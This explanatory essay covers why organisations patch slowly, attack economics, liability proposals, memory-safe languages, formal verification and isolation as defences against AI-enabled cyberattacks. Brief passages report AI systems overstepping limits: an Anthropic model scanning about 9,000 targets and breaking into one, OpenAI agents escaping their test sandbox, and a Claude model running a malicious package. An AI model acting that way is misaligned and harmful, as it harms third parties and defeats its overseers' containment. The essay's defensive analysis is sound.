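The patch also has to come from the right supplier. In 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL. Web server operators could update quickly, but operators of firewalls or industrial controls that contained OpenSSL had to wait weeks for each maker to rebuild and test its product. If the maker had gone out of business, no patch came. Hospitals also wait for the makers of scanners and infusion pumps to approve changes, and small water utilities often wait for the contractor who set up their controls.

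The next obstacles are testing and downtime. The cloud firm patches a few machines, watches for problems, then patches the rest in batches while other machines handle the traffic. The hospital can't switch off a scanner while patients are waiting for it, and a patch that broke the link between the laboratory and the wards could harm a patient. The utility has no spare gateway to test on, and its only IT worker also handles billing and email, so the patch waits for the next planned shutdown.

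Some equipment never gets a patch because its maker no longer supports it. In the electricity industry magazine POWER, Leo Simonovich of Siemens Energy writes that he expects a glut of unsupported products in 2026. He thinks many companies will secure their current versions and abandon the older ones.

### How long installation takes

CISA, the US cyber security agency, keeps a public list of flaws that attackers have already used, which organisations have the most reason to patch. Verizon studied how more than 13,000 organisations handled these flaws, and CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* summarises the results. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, adds detail from Qualys, a company that sells patching tools and supplied Verizon with data. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant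 finds* gives Google's estimates of how soon attackers start using a flaw, measured from the day its patch comes out.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Average time from patch to first attack (Google) | −1 day | −7 days |
| Median time to patch a listed flaw fully (Verizon) | 32 days | 43 days |
| Share of listed flaws patched fully (Verizon) | 38% | 26% |
| Share of cases still open after 28 days (Qualys) | 27% | 35% |

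In 2018 the average time to the first attack was 63 days. The negative figures mean that attackers now start, on average, before a patch exists. The average covers only exploited flaws, and a few that attackers used secretly for months can lower it a lot, so it doesn't mean that attackers get to every flaw first.

A patch that comes too late for the first victims is still useful, because more attackers follow. In 2025, at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's file-sharing system, SharePoint, before Microsoft had fixed it. Help Net Security reports that three more did so after the patches came out. One of the groups that exploited the flaw used it to spread ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay.

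Verizon's figures suggest that organisations can fix only a limited number of flaws each year. The median number of listed flaws that an organisation had to patch rose from 11 to 16, while the overall share fixed fell from 38% to 26%. That works out to about four flaws fixed in each year. The estimate is rough because it multiplies a median by an overall share, but it fits what Abbasi found. Qualys counts an "instance" each time one listed flaw appears on one machine, and its total grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Organisations closed more instances in 2025 than ever before but still fell behind. Some of the growth in instances may come from Qualys scanning more machines.

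Abbasi also gives a median of nine days from detecting a flaw to closing it. This figure probably differs from Verizon's 43 days because the two measure different things. If a company patches most of its machines in a week and the last few in six weeks, its median time per machine is short, but the flaw remains somewhere on its network for six weeks. During that time, an attacker who can search the whole network needs to find only one unpatched machine.

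These figures mostly predate AI's effect on the search for flaws. Verizon's incidents end in October 2025 (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*), and *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, did not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches. Since then, AI has found thousands of flaws. If open-source maintainers cleared their backlog of reports, every hospital and utility would have more patches to install. An organisation that can fully fix about four urgent flaws a year would then fix a smaller share of its urgent flaws, unless patches became much easier to install.

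Abbasi concludes that organisations need software that installs patches without waiting for human approval. Abbasi's employer, Qualys, sells such software, but the argument is sound for ordinary office computers. However, automatic installation also spreads faulty updates quickly. In July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike automatically sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, some of them in hospitals. A sensible compromise is to update a small share of machines automatically, wait a few hours and then update the rest, as cloud firms do.

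Even instant patching would not prevent most intrusions. Attackers used exploits to get in in only 31% of the breaches in Verizon's study and 32% of the intrusions that Mandiant investigated. The rest began in other ways, such as a phone call that tricked somebody into giving up a password. A patch also doesn't necessarily remove an attacker who is already inside. Kutscher describes malware on gateways and routers that routinely survived repairs and restarts, and in some cases remained for nearly 400 days. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so by then they could no longer find out how the malware had got in.

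### WannaCry's long tail

The US National Security Agency had known for years about a flaw in Windows and had an exploit for it called EternalBlue. After hackers obtained the exploit, the agency warned Microsoft, which released a patch in March 2017. A working version of the exploit became public about a month later, and a month after that the WannaCry worm used it to infect hundreds of thousands of computers. WannaCry encrypted their files, demanded a ransom and spread without anyone having to click on anything.

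American prosecutors linked the attackers to North Korea. Murphy and Stone put the losses at more than $4 billion, although the attackers collected only about $250,000. Murphy and Stone argue that calling this a zero-day attack is misleading, because Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier for the versions of Windows it still supported.

In England the worm disrupted about 80 of the 236 trusts that run the National Health Service's hospitals and other services. More than half of these had no infected machines, but some had shut down email and other systems as a precaution, which interfered with care. Most of the infected computers ran Windows 7, for which a patch was available, so delays in installing patches did more harm than a lack of them.

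The damage continued after a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, found a way to stop the worm. NotPetya used the same flaw in June 2017, soon after WannaCry and more than three months after the patch. In August 2018, staff at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC connected a new machine to the factory network without checking it properly. The machine carried a variant of WannaCry, which stopped production at several plants nearly a year and a half after Microsoft had fixed the flaw.

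### Pumps, turbines and other operational technology

A water utility's pumps are usually controlled by programmable logic controllers, small rugged computers that follow simple rules such as starting a pump when a tank runs low. Utilities buy them to last for decades. Installing a patch typically means stopping the process, and engineers worry that the patch might change how the equipment behaves. Palo Alto Networks' *How Legacy CVEs Continue to Shape OT Security* says old flaws remain unfixed in industrial networks because of long lifecycles, short maintenance windows and the need to run without interruption.

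Most of these flaws aren't urgent. Dragos' *Launched*, the introduction to the security firm's yearly review of industrial systems, reports that only 3% of the flaws it assessed in 2025 needed immediate action. Another 71% could wait for the next maintenance period or for some other protection, and 27% didn't warrant a repair. One reason so few are urgent is that many controllers accept commands from any computer that can reach them, without requiring a password. An attacker who can reach such a controller doesn't need a flaw, so patching one achieves little. For a quarter of the advisories Dragos examined, the maker offered neither a patch nor any other remedy.

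This makes it especially important to keep attackers away from the controllers. Many engineers once relied on an "air gap", meaning that the plant had no connection to the outside world. Robert Lee, the head of Dragos, describes in the company's *Preparing Critical Infrastructure for the AI Revolution* (2026) how industrial networks lost their isolation over roughly thirty years. Each new connection had a reasonable purpose. Managers wanted live production figures, suppliers wanted to repair machines remotely, and a small utility couldn't afford to send someone to every pumping station.

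Some controllers are now directly reachable from the internet. In its *Intelligence-Driven Active Defense Report 2026* (2026), Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection for such devices, counts nearly 20 million internet-reachable devices related to operational technology. Many may control nothing dangerous, but attackers have used such connections to do damage. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory that the FBI issued with CISA and other agencies in April and updated in July, describes an ongoing campaign against internet-connected controllers. The attackers tampered with the files that hold the controllers' instructions and changed the data on operators' screens. They targeted water, energy and local government, and some victims suffered disruption and financial losses, according to HSToday's *CISA,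 FBI and EPA Update Advisory on Iran-Affiliated Threats to Critical Infrastructure*.

Operators who can't patch have several other ways to protect a plant:

- **Segmentation** puts a barrier between the office network and the controls and lets only a few kinds of traffic through. It fails if a supplier's remote connection goes around the barrier, or if both networks rely on the same login server.
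- **Allow-lists** let a computer run only programs that the operator has approved. They block most new malware, but an attacker can still misuse the approved program that engineers use to reprogram the pumps.
- **Manual operation** keeps the water flowing while the computers are down. It needs enough people who know how to do it, and a utility with sixty pumping stations and six operators can't staff them all.

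Governments now ask operators to prepare to cut themselves off altogether. CISA started its CI Fortify initiative in May 2026, and TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* reports that operators should be ready to work in isolation for weeks to months. They should assume that the internet, telephones and suppliers may be unreliable, and that attackers may already have some access to the controls. The assumption about attackers is reasonable, given that Volt Typhoon spent years inside American utilities. In July, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and foreign partners published a guide to isolation.

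Isolating control systems takes more than unplugging a cable, because they may depend on the office network for logins, the correct time or backups, and stop working properly without it. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* therefore advises water utilities to map every connection, including suppliers' access, remove the dependencies, test the isolation plan before they need it, and keep a paper copy of the plan.

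Two trends make recovery harder. Kutscher reports that ransomware gangs now target victims' backups as well as their files. He advises organisations to keep backups outside their main login system, in storage that nobody can alter. Lee warns that some companies are starting to let AI make operating decisions at battery, solar and wind farms, and that they may lose the ability to run these sites without it. A site could then be well protected against intruders but have no staff who know how to operate it manually.

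Most operators would also struggle to tell that they were under attack. Dragos estimates that fewer than 10% of operational technology networks have any monitoring, according to SecureWorld's *OT/ICS Report*. In 30% of the cases Dragos handled in 2025, the investigation began with somebody's hunch that something was wrong.

### Why slow organisations may lose anyway

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone argue that the debate over whether AI favours attack or defence is largely irrelevant to most companies. Models of that balance assume that defenders respond to danger by spending more and can improve in time. Google fits that assumption, but "trailing-edge organisations", as Murphy and Stone call them, run old software, employ too few security staff and take months to adopt what others already use. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses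 had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40% used a second login step besides a password.

Many of these businesses have got away with it because nobody bothered to attack them. Skilled attackers were few, their time was expensive, and some feared arrest. Murphy and Stone compare an attacker's costs with his expected return. An attack is worth launching if:

*p* × *V* > *c*

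where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is what the attacker gains and *c* is the cost of trying. Take a small firm that an attacker has a 2% chance of robbing of $20,000. The expected gain is $400, so an attack that costs $2,000 of skilled labour isn't worthwhile. If AI does the work for $50, it is. To make the attack unprofitable again, the firm would have to cut the chance of success from 2% to below 0.25%, although nothing about the firm has changed.

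AI may also make attackers harder to catch. Investigators identify them partly by their habits, such as reused code and working hours, and an AI can write new code at any hour. Attackers are also turning published patches into exploits faster, so a company that is slow to install patches has to become faster than careful companies are today to keep its risk at the present level.

Defensive AI would help these organisations too. Software that lists every machine automatically could have found the application that Equifax missed. But each company has its own mixture of systems, so setting up such a tool takes money and staff that a slow organisation lacks. Murphy and Stone argue that faster patch-writing helps even less, because many attacks succeed long after a patch is ready. If thousands of companies wait until they are attacked and then all try to hire security experts at once, there won't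 be enough to go around.

There are two good objections to this argument. The first is that breaking in is only part of a criminal's business, and AI doesn't make victims pay. CyberScoop reports that 69% of ransomware victims in Verizon's data refused to pay, and that the median payment fell slightly to about $140,000. If small firms have little to steal and won't pay, they may remain poor targets. But this offers no protection against a hostile state or a misaligned AI, neither of which needs to make a profit.

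The other objection is that a slow organisation can hand its security to a fast one. A clinic that moves its email and records to a large cloud service gets that company's patches without doing anything, and Murphy and Stone agree that cloud services fix flaws faster than customers who run their own software. This is probably the cheapest improvement for most small organisations. But a cloud service can't replace the controllers in a pumping station, and relying on one makes a break-in at the cloud company much more damaging.

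Events in 2026 support the claim about cheap attacks. When an Anthropic model mistakenly scanned about 9,000 targets and got into one, no human attacker had to decide that the victim was worth the trouble. It is still uncertain whether cheap attacks will lead to the large increase in attacks that Murphy and Stone predict, since the latest yearly figures from Mandiant and Verizon only cover 2025.

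### The weakest systems or the most important ones?

If the organisations that are slow to apply fixes were all small and easy to do without, these attacks would harm them but add little to the risk of catastrophe. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems, and fewer than a tenth of them supply most of the population. Hardening a few thousand large systems would therefore protect most Americans' water, even if attackers could get into all the smaller ones.

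This reasoning fails where weak systems give access to strong ones. Kutscher describes attackers who broke into online software companies, stole the keys those companies held, and used them to enter customers' systems. Even if a power company patches everything, an attacker can still get in through a small maintenance firm's laptop that the company trusts.

Weak systems also matter when many fail together. If five thousand small utilities use the same controller, an attacker with one working method can shut them all down in an afternoon. Neighbouring towns normally lend each other crews and spare parts after a breakdown, but they couldn't if they had all lost water at the same time.

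The answer depends on the route to catastrophe. Village waterworks don't matter to an attacker who wants one AI developer's model. In a long blackout or water failure, what matters most is how many sites fail at once and how long they take to recover. That is a reason to start with the largest operators, the suppliers who have access to many customers, and the equipment that many small operators share. The difficult cases are important systems that are also slow to install fixes, as England's hospitals were when WannaCry hit.

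### Who pays and who bears the loss

Suppose that better security would cost a water utility $200,000 a year and lower the yearly chance of a serious attack by two percentage points. An attack would cost the utility $3 million in repairs and the townspeople $40 million in closed businesses and illness. The utility would save an average of $60,000 a year, so to the utility the improvement looks like a waste of money. The utility and the town together would save $860,000 a year, more than four times the cost.

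Murphy and Stone point out that when a company leaks passwords or card details, much of the harm falls on its customers, and the company often suffers little more than bad publicity and a few firings. Equifax lost its chief executive and paid at least $380 million in compensation, but that was less than $3 for each person whose records it lost. At public bodies, managers who want to buy better protection may not be allowed to. Lee notes that boards and the commissions that regulate utilities sometimes limit what these bodies can spend on securing operational technology.

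In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin proposes making the owners and operators of equipment liable if an AI takes it over, for example by hacking, and uses it to do catastrophic harm. Everyone with equipment an AI might hijack would then have a reason to secure it, no matter who built the AI. Insurers would probably require better security before selling cover, much as they require sprinklers in warehouses.

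The proposal has serious weaknesses. A small utility can't pay for a catastrophe, so once the possible damages are enough to bankrupt it, larger ones give it no further reason to be careful. If the town owns the utility, the residents who lost their water would end up compensating themselves. Owners might also hide break-ins to avoid being sued, even though other defenders need to hear about them quickly. And it seems unfair to punish a hospital that installed every patch but was breached through a zero-day, when the AI's developer was far better placed to prevent the attack. Making the developer liable too would answer this last objection, and Buterin doesn't propose to rule that out.

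Murphy and Stone suggest a narrower rule, under which people could sue a company that lost their data only if it had failed to follow reasonable security practices defined by law. A company would then know what it had to do and be protected if it did it. They expect the rule to work better on large firms than on small ones, which may not know about it, and they want governments to pay for security checks at organisations that can't afford them. As they acknowledge, a rule about lost data doesn't cover every attack, since one that stops the pumps may not expose anyone's records.

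The European Union has put more of the burden on manufacturers. Its Cyber Resilience Act, which came into force in December 2024, covers most products that contain software. Manufacturers will have to design these products securely and provide security updates for as long as they expect people to use them, normally at least five years. Most of these duties apply from 11 December 2027, but from 11 September 2026 manufacturers will have to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of a company's worldwide sales, whichever is higher.

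This law is well suited to fixing the problem of missing patches, since a manufacturer can fix a flaw once for all its customers. It does much less to get patches installed. Most of its requirements also don't apply to products already on the market before December 2027 unless somebody substantially changes them, so a controller bought in 2020 could run without support until 2040. While the law was being negotiated, some security experts objected to the reporting rule because a government's collection of unpatched flaws would be an attractive target for hackers to steal. A separate European directive, NIS2, requires operators of essential services to manage their own security risks.

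American policy varies by industry. Operators of the high-voltage electricity grid must check for new patches to their more important systems at least every 35 days, then install them or write a plan to reduce the risk another way. Makers of new internet-connected medical devices must show regulators how they will supply patches. The rules for water systems are weaker. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cyber security in their inspections, but withdrew the instruction after several states and water associations sued.

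CI Fortify is voluntary, but the law firm Crowell & Moring expects courts, insurers and regulators to ask after an attack whether a company had followed it, according to its client note *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026). That may persuade a large power company with its own lawyers. A small utility that can't afford a second IT worker needs funding more than legal pressure.

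### The open letter on collective defence

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies published an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* counted nearly 130 signatories. TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* reports that the list later passed 150 and included major banks and Hugging Face.

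The text, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, makes requests of four groups:

| Group | What the letter asks it to do |
|---|---|
| Every organisation | Treat defence as urgently as a live incident, fix the most dangerous weaknesses, and protect in some other way any system that it can't patch without disrupting essential services |
| Security and technology companies | Help operators of critical infrastructure install defences and check that fixes work |
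| Governments | Pay for defence at essential services that lack money or staff, share intelligence, and impose costs on attackers |
| Leading AI companies | Give defenders access to models, significant funding, training and practical help |

These requests are sensible and address much of what delays patches at hospitals and small utilities. The letter notes that security teams there have lacked resources for years, and asks companies to send people as well as software. It also proposes measuring progress by how many organisations are protected, how quickly defenders contain attacks and whether fixes work. Those would be better measures than the number of flaws found.

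The letter contains no deadlines or sums of money, and no signatory promises to protect a particular number of hospitals or utilities. SecurityWeek's headline calls it a pledge, but nobody could say in a year that a company had broken it. The letter asks governments to spend money, but it doesn't ask them to make software companies or AI developers liable for the damage their products do. Many of the signatories also sell the AI models and security services that it urges others to adopt. They may well be right about the danger, and some have made separate commitments that people can check, such as OpenAI's offer of $1 billion in subsidised tools. Even with such tools, a utility with one IT worker will still need someone to come and install the patches.

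## Can systems be built so that whole kinds of attack fail?

A utility with one IT worker would need fewer patches if its software had fewer flaws. Patching removes flaws one at a time, after programmers have made them. Engineers can also build systems in which a whole kind of flaw can't occur, or can't lead to disaster when it does. They can write programs in a safer language, prove that a program behaves as intended, isolate its parts from one another, or fit a physical device that limits the damage whatever the computers do.

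### Memory-safe languages

A running program keeps its data in numbered slots in the computer's memory. C and C++, the languages most operating systems are written in, leave programmers to keep track of which slots hold what. A memory error occurs when the program reads or writes the wrong slots.

Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, was a memory error. To check that a connection still worked, a computer could send a server a short message, state its length, and ask for it back. An attacker could send one letter, claim that it was 64,000 letters long, and get back the letter followed by whatever lay next to it in memory, which sometimes included passwords. Errors that let an attacker *write* past the end of a message are worse, because the attacker may be able to change what the program does next. Another common error is "use-after-free", in which a program releases some memory but keeps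 using it after it has been filled with something else.

Rust, a newer language that is about as fast as C, prevents both. It stores the length of each piece of data and checks it, so a program with Heartbleed's mistake would stop instead of leaking passwords. To prevent use-after-free, Rust's compiler, the tool that turns a programmer's text into a working program, tracks which part of the program owns each piece of data. It rejects any program that might use the data after its owner has released it. Programmers can relax some of the rules in blocks marked "unsafe", which they need for jobs such as controlling hardware directly.

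The best evidence that this works comes from Android, Google's operating system for phones. Google wrote more and more of its new Android code in Rust and left most of the old C++ in place. The Hacker News (2025) reports that Android's yearly count of memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. Their share of all Android's flaws fell from 76% to 24% over six years, according to *The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. That share dropped below 20% in 2025. The number of memory-safety flaws could fall without a rewrite of the old code because developers kept fixing that code and added few new memory errors.

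*Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Google's engineers had found one memory-safety flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 per million for C and C++. The gap is so large that it hardly matters that one flaw is a tiny sample, or that people have had much longer to search the C and C++ code. If searchers had missed 99 of every 100 memory-safety flaws in the Rust code, it would have only 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of what they had already found in C and C++.

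The one flaw was in an unsafe block, in software that reads image files, and Google caught it before release. On most phones, the error would have crashed the program before an attacker could exploit it, because Android's memory manager leaves inaccessible memory around large pieces of data. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in unsafe blocks.

Rust also seems to save Google time. Vander Stoep reports that reviewers spend about 25% less time on a Rust change than on a C++ one, and that developers undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Teams may have picked Rust for the easier projects, but he compared changes of similar size made by overlapping groups of engineers. So a company starting a new program has little reason to choose C++ to save money.

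IFP cites an estimate that memory errors make up about 70% of the security flaws in C and C++ code, so perfect memory safety would still leave about 30%. When developers removed 90% of the flaws, an attacker still had a roughly even chance against the program that gained 20 flaws with each release. If 14 of those 20 were memory errors and the developers prevented them by switching to Rust, the attacker's chance would fall to about one in five.

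Some of the worst flaws are in the other 30%, that memory-safe languages don't prevent. Log4j, which attackers exploited around the world in 2021, was written in Java, a memory-safe language. Rewriting the software in Rust would not have fixed the weak passwords and open services that Anthropic's models exploited in 2026.

### Translating old code

Old C code is the harder problem, because translating it by hand requires understanding both the program and Rust. DARPA's TRACTOR ("Translating All C to Rust") programme pays researchers to automate the work. *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* (Barrett-Wilt, 2025) describes a $5 million award to a team from four universities. Intel's *IDEAS for TRACTOR* describes another team's approach, which uses a language model for all the translation. Its first aim is a safe and correct version, with improvements left for later.

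Rust's compiler rejects any translation that breaks the memory rules outside unsafe blocks, which makes AI translation less risky. But it doesn't check whether the new program does the same thing as the old one. Developers rely mostly on tests for that, and tests can miss differences. When researchers used AI to translate six interpreters (programs that run other programs) from C to safe Rust, the translations passed every test supplied with the originals but failed between 8% and 38% of a second set of tests.

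IFP wants a new non-profit to translate 100 million lines of important open-source code before 2030, at a cost of about $100 million. It estimates that this would save $2 billion, assuming that attackers exploit 0.5% of flaws, that each exploited flaw costs $4.8 million, and that fixing a flaw costs $3,000. On those assumptions, a flaw costs $27,000 on average, so the code would need to contain about 100,000 flaws for the saving to reach $2 billion. That is one flaw per thousand lines, which is close to Google's figure for C and C++. The share of flaws that attackers exploit is much less certain. If it were a tenth as large, the saving would be about $400 million, which is still four times the cost of the project.

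The estimate also assumes that people switch to the new versions. IFP concedes that many organisations are slow to update, that existing maintainers may not know Rust, and that attackers would turn to other methods, such as tricking staff.

Microsoft alone has about ten times as much C and C++ as IFP's whole project would cover. *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* discusses a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of replacing it all by 2030, with each engineer translating a million lines a month. The essay calls it "dangerously naive" to suggest that a few engineers could modernise such large programs in months. An engineer working normal hours would have to approve about a hundred lines a minute, which is too fast to read them, so checking that the new code was right would have to be automated.

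### Proving that a program is correct

Formal verification can check whether a program meets its specification. Suppose a hospital wants a program that sorts its waiting list by urgency. The programmers specify that no patient on the finished list may be less urgent than the next one. A program that always produces an empty list would meet this specification, so they add a second condition, that the finished list must contain exactly the same patients as the original.

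A proof then shows that the program meets both conditions for every possible list, including lists that nobody would have thought to test. It doesn't show that the program will finish quickly or that strangers can't read the list, because the specification doesn't require either.

People write these proofs with software such as Lean, which checks every step. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) gives a very small example, a few-line proof that an addition function is correct for all natural numbers, which no set of tests could cover.

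The best-known verified program is seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of C. A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program can do, so an attacker who takes it over usually gets the whole machine. Under seL4, a program needs a "capability", which works like a key, to send another program a message or touch its memory. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, by some of the kernel's developers, sets out what they have proved:

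- The C code always behaves as the specification predicts.
- No program can ever gain more authority than the system's access policy gives it.
- No program can change data unless the policy allows it.
- In a suitably configured system, no program can learn another's data without permission. This proof leaves out timing, so a program might still learn a secret by measuring how long something takes.

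All of this assumes that the processor works as its makers describe.

The original proof took roughly 20 person-years. At that rate, a program of a million lines would take 2,000 person-years, and large programs are probably harder to verify per line. Cyberagentur (2026), a study for the German government's cyber security research agency, concludes that formal verification has never been widely used in industry and that nobody yet knows how to extend it to whole systems.

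AI could change this, because a proof is one of the few things it can produce that nobody has to take on trust. A person has to check every patch an AI writes, but the proof checker Lean automatically rejects incorrect proofs. People still have to read the specification, which is often much shorter than the proof.

There are already some impressive examples. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* describes lean-zip, a file-compression library that Lean developer Kim Morrison built with Anthropic's Claude Code in about 660 sessions. In zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development*, Ethereum researcher Yoichi Hirai describes approving AI-written code and proofs on his phone in a café, at 200 to 600 changes a day. Large companies use Lean too. Lean (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business runs a privacy tool backed by more than 12,000 lines of proof, and that Microsoft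 is verifying its main cryptographic library after rewriting it in Rust. Microsoft's engineers don't have to write in a special style to suit the proofs.

These cases show that AI can write long proofs about useful programs, but not how much cheaper the proofs have become. Morrison and Hirai are experts, and both chose programs with unusually clear rules. A compressed file must expand to exactly the original, which is much easier to specify than correct behaviour for a hospital's records system. Hirai (2026), in *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*, says that verification is "cheaper than ever" but asks how anyone can know that a proved statement matches reality. He recommends simpler programming languages, whose rules fit on a few pages that people can check.

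### The helicopter test

DARPA had already shown in 2017 that a small amount of verified code could protect a much larger system. Its HACMS programme worked on the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized Boeing helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013, professional hackers working for DARPA broke into the helicopter and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere. Fisher explains in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their defences on a small quadcopter and that Boeing's engineers then applied them to the helicopter.

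The helicopter had one computer for flying and another, the mission computer, for the camera and the radio link to the ground. All the mission software ran as a single program on Linux, so a flaw in the camera software could give an attacker a way to command the aircraft. The engineers rebuilt it in four steps:

1. They moved the whole program into a virtual machine, a simulated computer, running on seL4. This added no security by itself but made the next step possible.
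2. They split the program across several virtual machines, with only narrow channels between them.
3. They rewrote communications, encryption and mission management as small programs that ran directly on seL4, in a language that prevents memory errors. The camera stayed on Linux, in its own virtual machine.
4. They worked out what an attacker could do from each part. From the camera he could send false images, but he couldn't read the encryption keys or give flight commands.

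Then they let hackers attack the helicopter in flight, with a safety pilot on board. The hackers had all the code and documentation, and the engineers had given them full control of the camera's virtual machine. A second attack came from a virus on a USB stick that somebody had plugged in during maintenance. The attacks damaged some subsystems, but the helicopter completed its route and the pilot never touched the controls.

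DARPA later let hackers at DEF CON, a security conference, try to break into a quadcopter. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo*, attackers broke into an ordinary quadcopter through its camera, replaced its encryption keys and flew it to their own base, but couldn't do the same to the verified version.

The helicopter test is convincing because the attackers started with more than a real attacker would normally have. But the designers ruled out some attacks, such as jamming the radio, and assumed that nobody could break the encryption. They also needed to ensure that the camera could never fly the aircraft, which is a goal that isolating components from each other can enforce. A bank wants to make only the payments its customers intend, and that depends on what large, complicated programs do even when they are isolated. *Formally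 Verified Software in the Real World* concedes that the method helps less when security depends on many trusted components or on very large ones.

DARPA (2025) reports that parts of government and industry have since adopted HACMS tools. Collins Aerospace (2025) ran unmodified existing software for a group of drones in a virtual machine on seL4. It has done this only in simulation so far, but the result suggests that companies won't always need to rewrite old software to contain it.

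### Isolation and small trusted cores

Most of the helicopter's software remained unverified, and the camera software probably had many flaws. The engineers made sure that only a small part of the system had to be correct. Security engineers call this part the trusted computing base.

A small core helps even if nobody proves it correct. At one memory flaw per thousand lines, a core of 10,000 lines has about ten flaws and a core of a million lines has about a thousand. Fixing most of them helps far more when there are only ten, so shrinking the core can make a hopeless patching job manageable.

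Browser sandboxes apply the same idea to web pages. But a sandbox is also software with flaws that attackers can exploit, and complicated software has a large attack surface. Chrome's team found one such sandbox flaw after 13 years, and OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment through a flaw in another company's product.

Another part of isolation is least privilege, which means giving each person and program only the access their job requires. The security company that ran Claude Mythos 5's malicious package neglected this by keeping useful credentials on a machine used to open suspicious files. Least privilege requires no new technology, but it is tedious to maintain because people ask for more access when they need it and rarely ask to have it removed.

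Separate hardware gives stronger isolation. Two programs on one processor share parts of it, and small delays can sometimes reveal one program's secrets to the other. Running them on different computers removes that leak. A water utility can also send its pump readings to the office through a data diode, a cable with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other, so that no signal can travel back. But staff can then no longer adjust the pumps from the office, and that remote control is often why the utility connected them.

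### Keeping the worst outcome out of digital reach

All these methods try to keep an attacker from taking control. Engineers at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, assume the attacker will succeed. Steffenson describes their method, Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering, in *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*. A company identifies the functions that must not fail, works out exactly how it delivers them, and redesigns the plant so that no digital attack can cause the worst failures.

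Consider a chemical plant that heats a liquid in a sealed steel vessel. It normally runs at a pressure of 6 bar, and the vessel is rated for 10. The worst outcome is an explosion that kills the staff. The engineers trace how an attacker could cause one and find that he would have to keep the heater on, disable the automatic shutdown, and make the operators' screens show a normal pressure. All of these depend on computers, so they add a spring-loaded relief valve:

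| Pressure | What should happen | Can an attacker prevent it by computer? |
|---|---|---|
| 7 bar | The controller turns down the heat | Yes |
| 8 bar | The safety computer shuts off the heater | Yes, if he gets into that too |
| 9 bar | The relief valve opens | No |

The valve is a disc that a spring holds shut. If the disc has an area of 20 square centimetres, a pressure of 9 bar pushes on it with a force of 1,800 newtons, and the engineers set the spring to give way at that force. At 6 bar the force is only 1,200 newtons, so the valve stays closed. When the valve opens, the vapour escapes through a pipe to a tank and the pressure stops rising. The attacker has ruined a batch and stopped production for a day, but has not killed any of the staff.

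The valve works only if vapour can escape through it as fast as the heater produces it. So the engineers choose a heater physically too small to overwhelm the valve, and they have to repeat the calculation if anyone later buys a bigger one. Somebody also has to test the valve in case it has rusted shut.

The protection that physical safety devices provide doesn't depend on how clever the attack is, which makes them especially attractive against AI. However, most of them work by stopping the equipment, and stopping a power grid or a hospital is itself harmful. They can still shorten the outage. A mechanical limit that keeps an attacker from destroying a large transformer may cut a blackout from many months to a few hours. These devices do nothing for a bank's records or an AI developer's model weights, which have no physical safety limit.

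Steffenson argues that such redesigns are becoming a better bargain because companies can pay for them once, while the cost of monitoring and responding to attacks keeps rising. He gives no figures, and rebuilding a plant around a relief valve may be expensive even though the valve itself is cheap.

### Does the endgame favour defence?

In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Buterin says he thinks these improvements will eventually make cyber security "very defense-favoring", a state he calls the "endgame". He accepts that if only an attacker has a superhuman tool for finding flaws, the attacker will find many. But he expects that once such tools are widely available, developers will run them on every program and find all the flaws before release.

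His evidence includes a graph in which the number of bugs per thousand lines of code falls over time. The graph comes from a survey by GPT Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. It is weak evidence because different studies count different things as bugs, and an AI can easily plot their results on one line as though they were comparable. The graph also assumes that developers use top-quality security techniques, but attackers look for the software with the worst security.

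Even an accurate graph wouldn't prove Buterin right. If the number of bugs per line falls by a factor of ten while programs become ten times longer, each program has as many bugs as before. People can also count only the bugs they have found, and Firefox looked much safer before Mythos searched it. Google's figures for Android are better evidence for Buterin's view than his own graph because they compare two programming languages in the same product, though they cover only memory errors.

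Buterin has a better argument about *AI 2027*, which describes a huge number of superintelligent AIs that can transform the world in a few years. He replies that if they can't even write code without these flaws, they aren't as powerful as the scenario claims. This is a fair point against anyone who assumes that attackers have superintelligence while defenders still run today's software. It shows that secure code would be possible in such a world, but not that people would have installed it in time.

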